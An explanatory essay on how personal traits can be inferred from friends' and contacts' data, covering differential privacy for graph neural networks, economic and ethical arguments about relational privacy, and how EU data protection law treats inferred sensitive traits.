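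On Facebook data, CARIBOU reached 74.0% at an epsilon of 1, compared with 68.5% for GAP, 79.0% without noise and 51.1% without ties. Each figure is the best of several runs, so it is somewhat optimistic. At an epsilon of 8 or more, rival methods did better than CARIBOU on the same data.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked their own model to test its protection. Without noise, the LinkTeller attack identified Facebook ties with an AUC of 0.977. With noise, the AUC fell to 0.463 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.462 at 32. An epsilon of 32 gives almost no formal guarantee, so a better attack might still succeed even though the noise defeated this one. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that combining edge-level noise with a separate defence against leaks of the graph's structure reduces accuracy only slightly.

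### Protecting the whole person

Sajadmanesh and colleagues also gave figures for node-level privacy, including 63.2% for the Facebook students at an epsilon of 8. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, found that these were obtained with too little noise. The earlier analysis accounted for how removing a person changes their friends' sums but not the person's own sum, like leaving out Ana's own count in the example above. Xiang and colleagues calculate that the noise should be $2(D+1)$ times larger if nobody has more than $D$ friends, which is 202 times larger with a limit of 100.

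They then ran GAP with the corrected noise. For users of Twitch, a streaming site, it was 56.7% accurate at an epsilon of 8, while a private model that ignored ties was 60.4% accurate. Their own method reached 66.4% by training on small random pieces of the graph and limiting how often any one person appears in other people's pieces. This suggests that properly protected ties can still help, though in this case by only six percentage points. Xiang and colleagues later had to correct an error in their own privacy analysis, so such guarantees are easy to get wrong.

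"Node-level" privacy could hide whether a person has an account at all, or only whether the company used their record in training. Xiang and colleagues chose the second meaning because an account could in principle appear on every other user's list, so hiding it would take an impractical amount of noise. Under their definition, a person whose record is left out of training still appears in the lists of people who follow them.

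Strong node-level privacy does stop accurate inference from results that a company publishes separately for each person, such as a score or the list of numbers that a network computes for them. Xiang and colleagues prove that if each result is private, nobody can use them to classify people accurately. With ten equally common classes and an epsilon of 2, at most about 45% of the people assigned to a class would belong there. For a trait with a base rate of 3%, the same reasoning gives a maximum precision of about 19% at an epsilon of 2 and 8% at an epsilon of 1. The protection works by making the individual results nearly useless, so a company that wants useful scores for individuals has little reason to adopt it.

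### What other people's data still reveal

A company that wants a general model, or a few statistics, can have both accuracy and strong privacy. In their 2014 textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Aaron Roth explain what this does and doesn't protect, using the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes then raises his premium. The study has harmed him financially, though it may also persuade him to quit. Differential privacy compares the results with and without his data. The study would have reached the same conclusion without him, and his premium would still have risen, so it has not violated his differential privacy.

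The same thing happens with friends. In a network of a million users with at most 100 friends each, 30,000 might have the trait. Their friend lists might contain 300,000 entries, 60,000 of them for people who also have it, which gives the 20% in the earlier example. Removing one person changes the count of 60,000 by at most 200, with 100 entries on their own list and one on each friend's list. To publish both the 20% and the 3%, the company needs four such counts. If it splits an epsilon of 1 equally among them, it adds noise with a scale of 800 to each, which would typically move the 20% by about 0.3 percentage points.

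The company could therefore publish both shares almost exactly while giving everyone node-level privacy. Anyone who then saw the friend list of the woman in that example could still raise their estimate for her from 3% to 23%. Deleting her account before the count would not noticeably change either share. Whether the guess wrongs her is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

A model trained with node-level differential privacy can also allow inference from neighbours, on a larger scale. The training hides whether a particular person was in the data, but the model's weights still capture how friends' traits relate to a person's own. Anyone with the model and a person's friend list can use them to infer that person's traits, even if the person was never in the data.

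### When one person's record describes another

In the smoking example, the man's own record added nothing to what the others showed about smokers in general. But a friend's or relative's record can carry information about one particular person. Beigi and Liu note that such dependence between records weakens differential privacy's guarantee.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala's *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) illustrates this with a contagious disease. Bob lives with nine relatives, and the disease has infected either all ten of them or none. Someone asks how many people at Bob's address have it. One record changes the answer by 1, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise has a scale of 1. But the true answer is either 0 or 10. A published figure of 10 or more is about 22,000 times as likely if the family is infected, so it reveals Bob's infection. Leaving out Bob's record would hardly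 help him, since the true answer would still be 0 or 9.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also prove that no method can give useful answers and protect people against every attacker without some assumption about how the data arose. Differential privacy avoids stating such an assumption by guaranteeing only that it hides what a single record adds. This guarantee is strong when people's records are unrelated, but much weaker for a family with an infectious disease or for siblings, whose DNA comes from the same parents.

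Friends are less alike than the members of Bob's household, but there are many of them. Some systems add noise to data before it leaves a person's phone, so the company never receives reliable answers. Sajadmanesh and colleagues mention an earlier graph neural network of this kind, for a company that knows everyone's connections but receives only noisy versions of their other data.

Suppose every user's phone reports to a company whether its owner has the trait, with an epsilon of 1. The phone gives the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. One woman has 100 friends and sends no report. If she has the trait, about 20 of her friends do too, and about 36 phones will report it, most of them falsely. If she doesn't, about three friends have it and about 28 phones will report it. Seeing 36 reports raises the company's estimate for her from 3% to about 11%, assuming that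 each friend is separate evidence.

No single report is reliable, but the noise partly averages out over 100 friends. The odds that she has the trait have risen fourfold, although she reported nothing. With an epsilon of 1, her own report could have changed those odds by a factor of at most 2.7.

Arpita Ghosh and Robert Kleinberg (2017) studied this gap in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. They use "inferential privacy" for a limit on how much an output can change what an attacker believes about a person, including anything the attacker works out from other people's data. They show that differential privacy provides such a limit when people's data depend only weakly on one another, but the limit is looser than epsilon and loosens further as the dependence grows. In the extreme case of Bob's household, where all ten members share the same value, the limit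 is ten times epsilon.

### Stronger definitions and what they cost

One remedy is to treat a whole group as a single record. If the noise in Bob's case had a scale of 10, no published figure would be more than 2.7 times as likely with an infected family as with a healthy one. The figure would be too noisy to show whether ten people or none were ill, which would protect the family but make the figure less useful. Protecting a person together with 100 friends would take about 100 times as much noise as protecting one person.

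Changchang Liu, Supriyo Chakraborty and Prateek Mittal (2016) proposed a version that adds less noise, called dependent differential privacy, in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*. It scales the noise to how strongly the records depend on one another. If each of a person's 100 friends has a dependence of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise grows about elevenfold instead of a hundredfold. Someone has to estimate the dependence first, and an estimate that is too low adds too little noise to protect people. An estimate from one network may also be wrong for another, since homophily differs between networks.

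Kifer and Machanavajjhala later developed a more general framework, Pufferfish. The publisher lists the facts to keep secret, such as whether Bob is ill, and the ways in which people's data might depend on one another. The noise must hide those secrets under every listed dependence. This makes the assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. Listing more dependences gives broader protection but requires more noise, and the 2011 result implies that listing every conceivable dependence would make the output useless. Unlike with differential privacy, two Pufferfish releases that are each safe on their own may not be safe together.

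Even a stricter definition can leave the general pattern intact. In the network of a million users, eleven times as much noise would move the 20% figure by only about three percentage points. It would still be clear that people with the trait have far more friends who share it, and an outsider could use that difference to make guesses about individuals.

Most of these definitions also assume that the company holding the data is trustworthy, and they limit only what it releases. Snap, for example, estimates users' ages partly from their friends. A company can do this inside its own systems and act on the result without publishing anything, so a limit on what it releases would not affect the estimate.

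## Can a person opt out of being inferred, and should they be able to?

A person who doesn't want a company to guess a trait from their friends can hide their friend list, drop some ties, add misleading ones or leave the service. Most accuracy studies tested people who weren't trying to resist, so they are weak evidence of how well these defences work. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how well the first three could work against a simple program. The effect of the fourth has been measured on Twitter.

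### Hiding, dropping and adding ties

In the earlier invented example, 3% of people have a trait, and a woman with two friends who have it and eight who don't gets an estimate of 23%. If she hid her friend list and an outsider could see none of her friends, the estimate would return to 3%. But the outsider can often find some of them through the friends' own public lists. Finding one friend with the trait and four without it would give an estimate of 9%. Finding both friends with the trait and only three of the others would give 44%, which is higher than if she had left her list public. The company that runs the service would still have the whole list.

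Hiding information can also be a clue. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) classifies the ways one person's privacy depends on what other people reveal. One way is through difference, when most people disclose something and the person who refuses looks suspicious. The legal scholar Natalie Ram notes in a review for Jotwell that someone who tries to avoid this may stand out even more. If people with the trait hid their lists twice as often as everyone else, a hidden list alone would raise the estimated chance that a person has the trait from 3% to about 6%.

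Dropping both friends with the trait would cut the woman's estimated chance of having it from 23% to 0.7%, and dropping one would cut it to 4%. Dropping friends is in theory the most effective of the three defences, but she would be giving up people who may understand her situation best, and the company may keep a record of the old ties.

She could instead add friends without the trait. Each one lowers the odds by about 18%, so she would need twelve to get back to 3%. This probably works only against a program that counts all friends equally. A program like the one Fu and colleagues used on Weibo learns how much weight to give each tie, and it could give little to twelve strangers who share no friends with her.

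### Leaving the service

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how much a person's contacts reveal about what that person will write. They collected more than 30 million Twitter posts from 927 users and the 15 accounts that each user mentioned most. They then used information theory to calculate the highest probability with which any program could correctly guess a user's next word.

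With a user's own past posts, the limit averaged about 53%. The past posts of eight or nine contacts alone were enough to match that. The researchers then fitted a curve to estimate the limit with many more contacts, which came to 60.8% for the contacts alone and 64.0% for the contacts and the user together. The first figure is about 95% of the second, so Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform could reach about 95% of its potential accuracy for someone who deletes their account or never joins.

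Much of that accuracy comes from things that nearly everyone writes. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with strangers, the limit still reached 51.2%, because people use the same common words and discuss the same news. Real contacts raise it by another 9.6 percentage points, while contacts and the user together raise it by 12.8. Contacts therefore supply about three quarters of the gain over strangers, well below 95%.

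The study also measures how predictable people's text is, not their traits. Predicting that someone will write "the" after "in" reveals nothing about their health or politics. The researchers didn't follow anyone who left. All 927 people were active users, and the researchers chose their contacts based on whom they mentioned, which a platform couldn't do for someone who had never posted.

Posting less may help somewhat. Users who posted eight times a day were about 17% more predictable from a contact's posts than users who posted once a day. However, the margin of error was nearly as large as the difference, and people who post rarely may differ in other ways.

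### What a platform could do

A platform can do more to prevent inference than any one user can. When someone hides their friend list, the platform could also stop showing them on other people's public lists. This would protect them from inference by outsiders, but not by the platform. Adding noise to the data it publishes would hide individual ties but not the general pattern linking friends' traits.

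Limiting contact uploads protects non-users, but partial limits do little for people who are widely known. In the earlier example, where 30% of people have joined, cutting the share of members who upload from half to a tenth lowers the chance that the company has data on someone in ten address books from 80% to 26%. For someone in 50 address books, the chance would still be 78%. In the Friendster test on non-users, cutting the share of members who upload from 90% to 50% lowered the average privacy leak factor by only a quarter.

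A stricter rule would require the company to delete every number that matches no account as soon as the check is finished. Non-users would then never become nodes in the graph, however many people uploaded their numbers. The company could no longer suggest friends to them on the day they join, and outsiders would have to trust that it had deleted the numbers.

Companies have little commercial reason to adopt such rules. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, compares data with pollution. A factory would get rid of its pollution if it could do so for free, but a data company would keep the links between people because they are much of what makes the data valuable.

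### What one person's silence is worth

Other people's disclosures also reduce what a person gains by staying silent. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a model with a platform and two users. In the model, "leaked information" is the reduction in the platform's error in estimating something about a user.

Suppose the two users are Luis and Ruth. Full information about either is worth 1 to the platform. Luis would lose 0.50 if the platform knew everything about him, and Ruth, who cares much more about privacy, would lose 3. If their data were unrelated, the platform would satisfy everyone by buying Luis's for a little over 0.50 and not buying Ruth's, since she would want more than it is worth.

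Now suppose the two are so alike that either one's data reveals 90% of what the other's would. (Ruth's valuation and the 90% are illustrative.) If Luis sells, Ruth loses 2.70 worth of privacy whether or not she sells too. Refusing to sell would protect only the remaining tenth, so she will accept anything above 0.30. Likewise, if Ruth sells, Luis will accept anything above 0.05.

| | Luis | Ruth |
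|---|---|---|
| Loss if the platform knows everything | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Lowest price if their data are unrelated | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Lowest price if their data overlap by 90% and the other sells | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The platform gets both users' data for about 0.35. It gains 2 and the users lose 3.50 between them, so banning the trade would leave the three better off by 1.50 in total. Paying Ruth would not solve the problem, because the price reflects only the little privacy she has left to sell.

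People often say they value privacy but then give their data away for a free service, and some economists take this as evidence that they don't value privacy much. In the model, people who value privacy highly do the same, so the low price people accept for their data isn't a measure of how much they value privacy.

The harm depends on people valuing privacy differently. If Ruth's loss were 1 or less, the trade would create at least as much value as it destroyed, although the platform would take nearly all the benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices and can make people worse off. Their model is theoretical, and they did not measure actual data prices.

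They argue that a tax set separately for each person could restore the best outcome but would be impractical, and that a uniform tax might help under some conditions. They propose that a mediator process each person's data before the platform receives it, removing whatever is correlated with other people's data. Unlike anonymisation, which protects the person who shares the data, this protects the other people.

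The proposal is hardest to apply when people are most alike. In the example, removing everything Luis's data has in common with Ruth's would leave the platform with only about a tenth of the information about Luis. The mediator would also need Ruth's data to know what to remove, so Ruth would have to trust someone with it.

### The case that inference is not a privacy violation

The model assumes that Ruth loses privacy when someone makes a good guess about her. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography reject that assumption for guesses based on general patterns. They were responding to a dispute about the US census, and they include Dwork, Nissim and Smith, three of the founders of differential privacy.

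Another group had used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with data protected by differential privacy as with the 2010 census data, so the group concluded that the new protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues replied that this was how the protection should work. The predictor captures how names, places and ethnicity are related in the population. If a woman moves across the country or changes her name, the prediction for her can change even though her ethnicity has not.

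They also use the smoking example from Dwork and Roth's textbook. They write that to call the discovery that smoking causes cancer a violation of a smoker's privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly points out that if we measure privacy by comparing what an attacker knew before and after a data release, anything the attacker learns counts as a violation, including general knowledge.

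This argument is a strong defence of publishing the pattern, because a study that finds that friends tend to share a trait does not expose any particular person. It is a weaker defence of the whole process of inferring a trait from friends. In the smoking example, someone has already told us that the man smokes, but to make a guess about Ruth, a company must first collect her friend list and her friends' disclosures, which are facts about particular people.

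### The case that individual consent cannot govern it

In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction can be a violation even if it is wrong.

He replies to the smoking example that there is a "prediction gap" between knowledge about a population and a judgement about one person. A study establishes that smokers as a group get cancer more often, but treating Alice as a likely cancer patient because she smokes is a bet. This goes too far as a criticism of statistics, since a company that gives Ruth a 23% chance of having a trait may have calculated it correctly. It is more persuasive as a claim about fairness, because Ruth bears the consequences when the company acts on the bet.

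Mühlhoff argues that consent can't fix this because a user who agrees to share data is also deciding for others. If a few million Facebook users state their sexual orientation, the company could train a model on their data and apply it to everyone else. It wouldn't need to keep the names of the people it trained on. He therefore wants to limit the power of large companies to make such predictions, so that protection begins before anyone uses one.

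Viljoen illustrates the point about consent with a hypothetical case. Adam, a former gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company uses the photographs to train a program for the police, who then detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Adam consented and approves of the result, so giving him more control over his data, or paying him for it, would not help Ben.

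Viljoen thinks it is wrong to use data to create or worsen unjust relations between groups, but not wrong in itself to make people visible. She would therefore let a community decide together which uses to allow. She also warns that an individual veto could obstruct useful projects that need data on nearly everyone, such as managing a water supply or slowing an epidemic.

Barocas and Levy similarly conclude that privacy is "neither an individual choice nor an individual value". Friend-based inference combines two of the dependencies they describe. The tie between friends identifies whose disclosures to use, and their similarity makes those disclosures informative. In a passage quoted in Ram's review, Barocas and Levy point out that people can barely manage their own privacy choices, so expecting them to weigh everyone else's interests too would add to the burden.

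### Do friends do anything wrong by disclosing?

If a friend's disclosure harms Ruth, perhaps the friend should have kept quiet. Munch and Mainz start *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* with a case where this seems plausible. Peter posts a genetic test result showing he is at risk of heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, has the same risk and had kept it secret. Carl says Peter has violated his privacy, while Peter says he may share what he likes about himself.

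Munch and Mainz argue that, whatever we think of Peter, his case is unusual because everyone knows that identical twins share their genes. Usually people can't tell what others will infer from what they share. In another of their examples, Miles tells a friend he is worried about his brother's odd behaviour, taking care not to mention his brother's health. The friend happens to have read a lot of medical journals and works out what is wrong. It would be unfair to blame Miles, since a person can't have a duty that depends on facts they have no way of knowing.

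Friend lists illustrate their point. Learning that one more of the woman's friends has the trait may barely change the estimated probability that she has it, or may raise it above 50%, depending on how many of her friends are already known to have it. A friend who discloses the trait can't know which effect the disclosure will have. A duty to stay silent would also fall entirely on people who have the trait, so gay people, for example, would have to hide their orientation to protect their friends.

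Munch and Mainz conclude that sharing facts about oneself generally doesn't violate anyone else's right to privacy. They leave open whether companies that exploit the connections have duties to the people they make guesses about, and whether society owes its members regulation to limit the harm.

### One guess, three outcomes

Suppose Ruth has had depression and has told nobody outside her family. Several of her friends have posted about their own depression. A life insurer's program uses their posts to guess that she has had it too, and the insurer raises her premium.

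Bun and colleagues' argument implies that the general pattern did not violate Ruth's privacy. It doesn't settle whether the insurer may charge her more, which is a separate question about fair insurance. For Mühlhoff, the insurer violated her predictive privacy because it guessed without her knowledge and treated her worse as a result. On Viljoen's account, the higher premium is also wrong if it adds to the disadvantages of people with mental illness, and paying the friends for their posts would not change that. Each account allows for an objection to the insurer, so the disagreement in this case is mainly about whether to call the wrong a loss of privacy.

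The accounts differ more if the guess is correct but nobody uses it. Suppose the score sits in the insurer's database and no employee ever looks at it. Under Bun and colleagues' view, nothing has happened to Ruth that the general pattern didn't already make possible. Mühlhoff's definition requires only that unequal treatment could follow, so the stored score already counts as a violation. The score could leak, or a new manager could decide to use it, which is a reason to count it even though doing so may seem excessive. The definition works less well for helpful predictions, because a health service that used the same score to offer Ruth counselling would also be treating her differently. Viljoen's approach handles that case better because it takes into account what the prediction is for and who decided on it.

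In the third version, the insurer makes the same guess about Ruth's sister, Nadia, who has never had depression but volunteers for a helpline and has many friends who have had it. Her premium rises too. The insurer has learned nothing true about her health, so it is hard to explain what is wrong if privacy means control over one's secrets. Mühlhoff's account can explain it because it doesn't depend on the guess being accurate. Viljoen's can too, since Ben's detention is no better if he was never in a gang. One could instead treat Nadia's case as an ordinary error and let her appeal, but she would still have to discover the guess and disprove it, as with other wrong labels.

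When a trait is rare, most of the people a program flags are usually, like Nadia, people who don't have it, so an argument based only on correct guesses leaves out most of the people affected.

### Opting out of the score

The most workable opt-out would apply to a company's predictions, not to the data people share. The company would agree not to run its model on a person who opted out or store a score for them. That person's friends could still say what they liked, and researchers could still publish general patterns.

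To honour such an opt-out, the company must be able to recognise Ruth, so if she has no account it would have to keep her phone number or some other identifier. And if few people opt out, the choice may look suspicious, as a hidden friend list can. Not predicting sensitive traits by default would avoid both problems, because nobody would have to identify themselves or stand out to be left alone. Viljoen's objection to individual vetoes would then apply only to the exceptions, such as disease control, which a public body could approve openly.

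## Does European law protect inferred traits?

In the European Union, an insurer that guessed at Ruth's depression from her friends' posts would have to comply with data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Processing means almost anything a company can do with data, including storing it. Special category data includes data "revealing" political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The article doesn't mention inference, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has had to decide whether it covers inferred traits.

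### A partner's name

The case closest to inference from friends began in Lithuania. An anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state's ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. According to the CJEU's press release, *Teisingumo Teismo sprendimas byloje C-184/20* (2022), a man identified as OT ran an environmental organisation that received EU funds. He did not file a declaration, and the commission found that he had broken the law. He challenged the finding in a Lithuanian court, which asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed the publication. It also asked whether data that only indirectly disclosed someone's sexual orientation were special category data.

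In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU accepted that a partner's name is not sensitive in itself. But a reader can often tell a person's gender from their name, and so deduce both partners' sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had noted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The court did not accept that this difference in wording gave sexual orientation weaker protection. It pointed out that the GDPR defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of Article 9's stricter protection.

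The court therefore ruled that publishing data liable to disclose a person's sexual orientation indirectly is processing of special category data. It also ruled that EU law did not allow Lithuania to publish the names of partners, close relatives and acquaintances in this way. The formal answer on special categories covers only the publication of data that discloses sexual orientation, but the reasoning applies equally to a company that makes the deduction privately. In *Special category data by inference*, the law firm blog Inside Privacy called the reading very broad and expected it to significantly affect organisations that process personal data.

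The declaration discloses a single tie, which reveals the trait without any other information about the partner. A friend list is much weaker evidence, because a program also needs the friends' own disclosures and usually produces only a modest probability. OT did not settle whether the law protects a person against such a guess.

### Guesses that are uncertain or wrong

The next two judgments came closer to an answer. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Meta to stop combining users' Facebook accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. Visits to a gay dating site or a political party's page, for example, could reveal a sensitive trait. In *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt*, decided in July 2023, the CJEU held that linking such visits to an account is processing of special category data if doing so allows a sensitive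 trait to be revealed. This applies whether the trait belongs to "a user of that network or any other natural person", so Article 9 can apply even though Ruth has no account.

The court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out. In the earlier example based on the MIT error rates, most of the men whom the program labelled gay were straight. Under this judgment, those straight men have the same protection as the men labelled correctly. The judgment also covers people like Ruth's sister Nadia, whom a program wrongly labels as having had depression.

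*Lindenapotheke*, decided in October 2024, addressed whether uncertain inferences about health are protected. A competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon's marketplace, alleging that he processed customers' health data without their explicit consent. The medicines needed no prescription, so a buyer might have been shopping for somebody else. The Advocate General considered any conclusion about the buyer's health too speculative for the order details to count as health data. The court disagreed, holding that they are health data even if the medicines are meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability", as quoted in Haerting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. It also noted that an order can reveal the health of a third person, for instance when the customer has the medicine delivered to a relative.

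The court didn't say how high the probability has to be. MHC's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* describes the test as whether someone can link the product and its use to an identifiable person. Most people who buy a medicine probably take it themselves or know who will, so the case doesn't show that a probability of 23% is enough. A company that turns the 23% into a label such as "likely gay" is in a weaker position, because the label is information about the person's sexual orientation, and the *Meta* judgment protects such information even when it is wrong. A bare score is harder to classify, although its only purpose is to provide information about the trait.

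Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, has decided a case on similar evidence. In 2021 its data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers. Grindr argued that using the app does not reveal a person's sexual orientation, since its users include people of every orientation. The authority held that being a user strongly suggests that a person belongs to a sexual minority, and that this is enough for the GDPR's protection of sensitive data to apply. The Oslo District Court upheld the fine in 2024.

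### Holding a friend list and drawing a conclusion from it

If all data that could reveal a trait were special category data, every friend list would count, and a social network would need its members' explicit consent to keep one. The European Data Protection Board tried to avoid this in its guidelines on targeting social media users, adopted in final form in 2021. Under the guidelines, a platform does not fall under Article 9 just because it holds a lot of data from which someone could infer a trait. It stays outside if it doesn't make the inference and has taken steps to prevent anyone from making it or using it for targeting. A platform that infers that somebody is likely to vote for a certain party is processing special category data.

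This line is workable, but it predates the judgments and doesn't fully fit them. In the *Meta* case the court held that the company's aim is irrelevant, which suggests that a platform could fall under Article 9 without ever inferring a sensitive trait.

The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought a case that involved his friend list. He had commissioned an analysis of what could be inferred from his Facebook friends, and it indicated that he had done his civilian service with the Red Cross in Salzburg and that he was gay. The analysis shows what Meta could have inferred, not that Meta did so. Schrems also received advertisements aimed at gay people. According to the facts before the court, these were based on his friends' interests, including a product they had "liked", and not directly on his or his friends' sexual orientation. The advertisements are better evidence that Meta used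 data about his friends, since they show that this data helped to decide what he saw.

Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Meta argued that he had thereby made it public. Advocate General Rantos (2024), in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, advised that such a statement does not by itself allow a company to use data about a person's sexual orientation for personalised advertising. In October 2024 the Court of Justice agreed that the remark did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, such as data from other websites. It also ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without limiting how long it uses the data and which types it uses. It didn't rule separately on what Meta may infer from a friend list.

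### What Ruth could ask for

Suppose a social network in the EU gives Ruth a depression score based on her friends' posts and the address books of Luis and Nadia. The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that this includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, so a guess about Ruth qualifies. In *YS and Others* (2014), however, the court had held that a caseworker's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. Ruth's score is a conclusion about her, so it is much more like the examiner's marks in *Nowak*, though a company might argue that the model's reasoning is like the caseworker's analysis.

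The score concerns Ruth's health, so Article 9 prohibits it unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but Ruth has not given it, and her friends' consent doesn't extend to her. Another covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but her friends made only their own depression public. For a trait outside the special categories, such as age, the company can rely on its "legitimate interests" if Ruth's interests don't outweigh them. Creditworthiness is also outside the special categories, though consumer lenders face the separate limits on social network data and automated scoring described earlier.

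The company must also tell her. Article 14 requires an organisation that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person, within a month at the latest, what kinds of data it holds, why, and where they came from. Lawyers once disagreed about whether this covered data the organisation created itself. In *Másdi* (2024), a Hungarian case about Covid immunity certificates, the CJEU treated data generated by an authority as falling under Article 14. The same reasoning should apply to a score. But the duty does not apply if informing the person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a company that has only a phone number for Ruth may well claim this exception.

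Ruth can ask the company whether it holds data about her and get a copy, including the score. But a full explanation of the score would reveal which of her friends have had depression, and the GDPR doesn't allow one person's right of access to override the rights of others. In its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU said that a company that withholds an explanation to protect other people's data or trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Ruth might learn that "information about your contacts" raised her score, but not which contacts.

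Correcting the guess is harder. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but a 23% chance may be an accurate calculation even if Ruth has never been depressed. In *Nowak* the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data were collected, and that an exam candidate can't use the right to correct wrong answers. The guess is wrong if its purpose is to record whether she has had depression, but if its purpose is to estimate a risk, the company can reply that the estimate was sound. To dispute it, she would have to give the company the information about her mental health that she wanted to keep from it.

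Deletion serves her better, because if the company had no legal basis for the score, she can require it to erase the score whether or not it's correct. She can also object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must always stop. All these rights depend on Ruth knowing or suspecting that the company holds something about her, and a non-user has little reason to ask. The company may also want proof that the phone number is hers before it answers.

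### The friend who uploads

Luis and Nadia probably broke no rule. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", and its introductory text gives keeping addresses and social networking as examples. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish church had put information about her fellow parishioners on a web page, including that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The CJEU held that publishing information to an unlimited number of people on the internet is not a household activity, and that the foot injury was health data. Luis's upload was private, but a friend who wrote publicly that Ruth had been depressed might lose the exemption.

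The exemption doesn't extend to the company, because the GDPR's introductory text makes clear that the regulation still applies to organisations that provide the means for people's private activities. This division is sensible and matches Munch and Mainz's view that friends generally do no wrong by sharing facts about themselves. It also means regulators have to deal with the platform.

### Decisions about people without accounts

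The most important of those decisions concerns WhatsApp, which Meta owns. WhatsApp users can let the app read their address books to see which of their contacts also use it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its EU base is in Ireland, opened an inquiry in December 2018. It found that WhatsApp also uploaded the phone numbers of contacts who didn't use the app. The company replaced each of these numbers with a shorter code, deleted the original, and stored the code with a record of which users had that contact. When somebody new joined, WhatsApp could use the codes to tell which existing users knew them.

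WhatsApp argued that it handled these numbers only on behalf of its users and that the codes were anonymous, because each could stand for at least 16 numbers. The Commission rejected the first argument but initially accepted the second. Other national regulators objected, and in July 2021 the European Data Protection Board decided that the codes were personal data. The links to users helped identify the person behind a code. Someone whose number shares a code with 15 others is much easier to identify if she is the only one of the 16 who knows Luis and Nadia.

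The Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, up from the €30 million to €50 million in its draft. €75 million of the fine was for failing to inform non-users under Article 14. The Commission also required the company to publish a notice for non-users, while recognising that they are unlikely to visit its website. The decision establishes that a company owes duties to people who never joined, but it's about phone numbers and transparency, and the Commission didn't find that WhatsApp had inferred any traits of non-users.

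Later court rulings have been about who may sue. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 the court dismissed the action as inadmissible because it found that only the Irish decision bound the company. In February 2026 the CJEU overturned the dismissal and sent the case back. Its ruling didn't address whether the codes were personal data or whether WhatsApp had to inform non-users.

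A smaller Belgian case from 2020 gives clearer guidance on what a platform may do. The country's data protection authority fined the operator of Twoo, a social network, €50,000 for using members' address books to send invitations to people who had not joined. It accepted that a platform may check uploaded contacts against its member list if it then immediately deletes the non-members' details. The same rule would keep non-users out of a company's graph altogether.

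Companies have also inferred sensitive traits that people never disclosed to them. Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, sells addresses to advertisers, and from 2017 it used social and demographic statistics, not friend lists, to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. One man learned that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a party he found offensive, and he claimed €1,000 for the upset. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR does not automatically entitle a person to compensation. The man had to show damage, but it did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The case is good evidence that a company used inferred political views commercially, and it also shows how little an individual stands to recover.

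### A right to reasonable inferences

These rules give people more control over the data that goes into a model than over the inferences that come out. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued that inferences are "economy class" personal data, less protected than the data people supply, and that the CJEU had left people little power to challenge how others assess them. Their proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and inform important decisions.

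Before using such an inference, the organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

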